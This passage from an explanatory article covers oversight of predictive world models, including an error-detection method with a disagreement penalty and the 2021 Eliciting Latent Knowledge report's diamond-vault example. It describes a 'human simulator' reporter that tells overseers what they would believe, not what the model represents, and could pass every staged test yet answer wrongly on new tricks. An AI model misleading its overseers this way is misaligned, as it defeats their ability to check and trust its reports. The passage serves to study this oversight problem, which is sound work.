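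The method can respond to an error only after observing it. It would probably also miss the block in the maze, because a state that omits the block can match the prediction until the ball hits the block. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not on how often the robot fails.

Byrnes saw some promise in penalizing an agent for leaving the training data, but expected the obvious versions of this penalty to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and do research. The extra unfinished runs are a mild form of that problem. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task, the disagreement penalty gave the fewest failures when the world model no longer matched its observations, but the robot often stalled.

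### Eliciting latent knowledge

An overseer might want to ask a predictive model questions about the situation instead of checking for a fixed hazard. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described the difficulty of doing this in a report called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, a diamond is kept in a vault, a model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The model's state might represent the theft even though the predicted video looks normal.

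The proposal is to train a reporter, a network that reads the state and answers questions. The training labels come from people, who can be fooled by the video. Two very different reporters could fit these labels. A direct translator reports what the state represents, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

| Diamond | Picture in front of the camera | Direct translator | Human simulator |
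|---|---|---|---|
| present | no | "present" | "present" |
| gone | no | "gone" | "gone" |
| present | yes | "present" | "present" |
| gone | yes | "gone" | "present" |

The reporters differ only in the last row. If the training data include such a case and it fooled the labeller, training even penalizes the translator for answering correctly.

An intervention test could distinguish the translator from the simulator. The investigator would take the state of an empty vault with no picture and change only the part that represents the picture. The translator should still answer "gone", while the simulator should switch to "present". The investigator could check that the edit did not change the diamond variable by having the model predict what a guard would find behind the picture.

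The test requires a selective edit, which researchers have found hard to make even for an arm and a block. It also requires someone to know how the state represents the picture and the diamond. People can collect examples and check the answers for a trick they can stage themselves, but the 2021 report is mainly about situations that people don't understand well enough to label or stage. A reporter could pass every staged test by simulating a person who knows those tricks, then give a wrong answer about a new one. Interventions could expose some human simulators, but passing the tests would not prove that a reporter is a direct translator.
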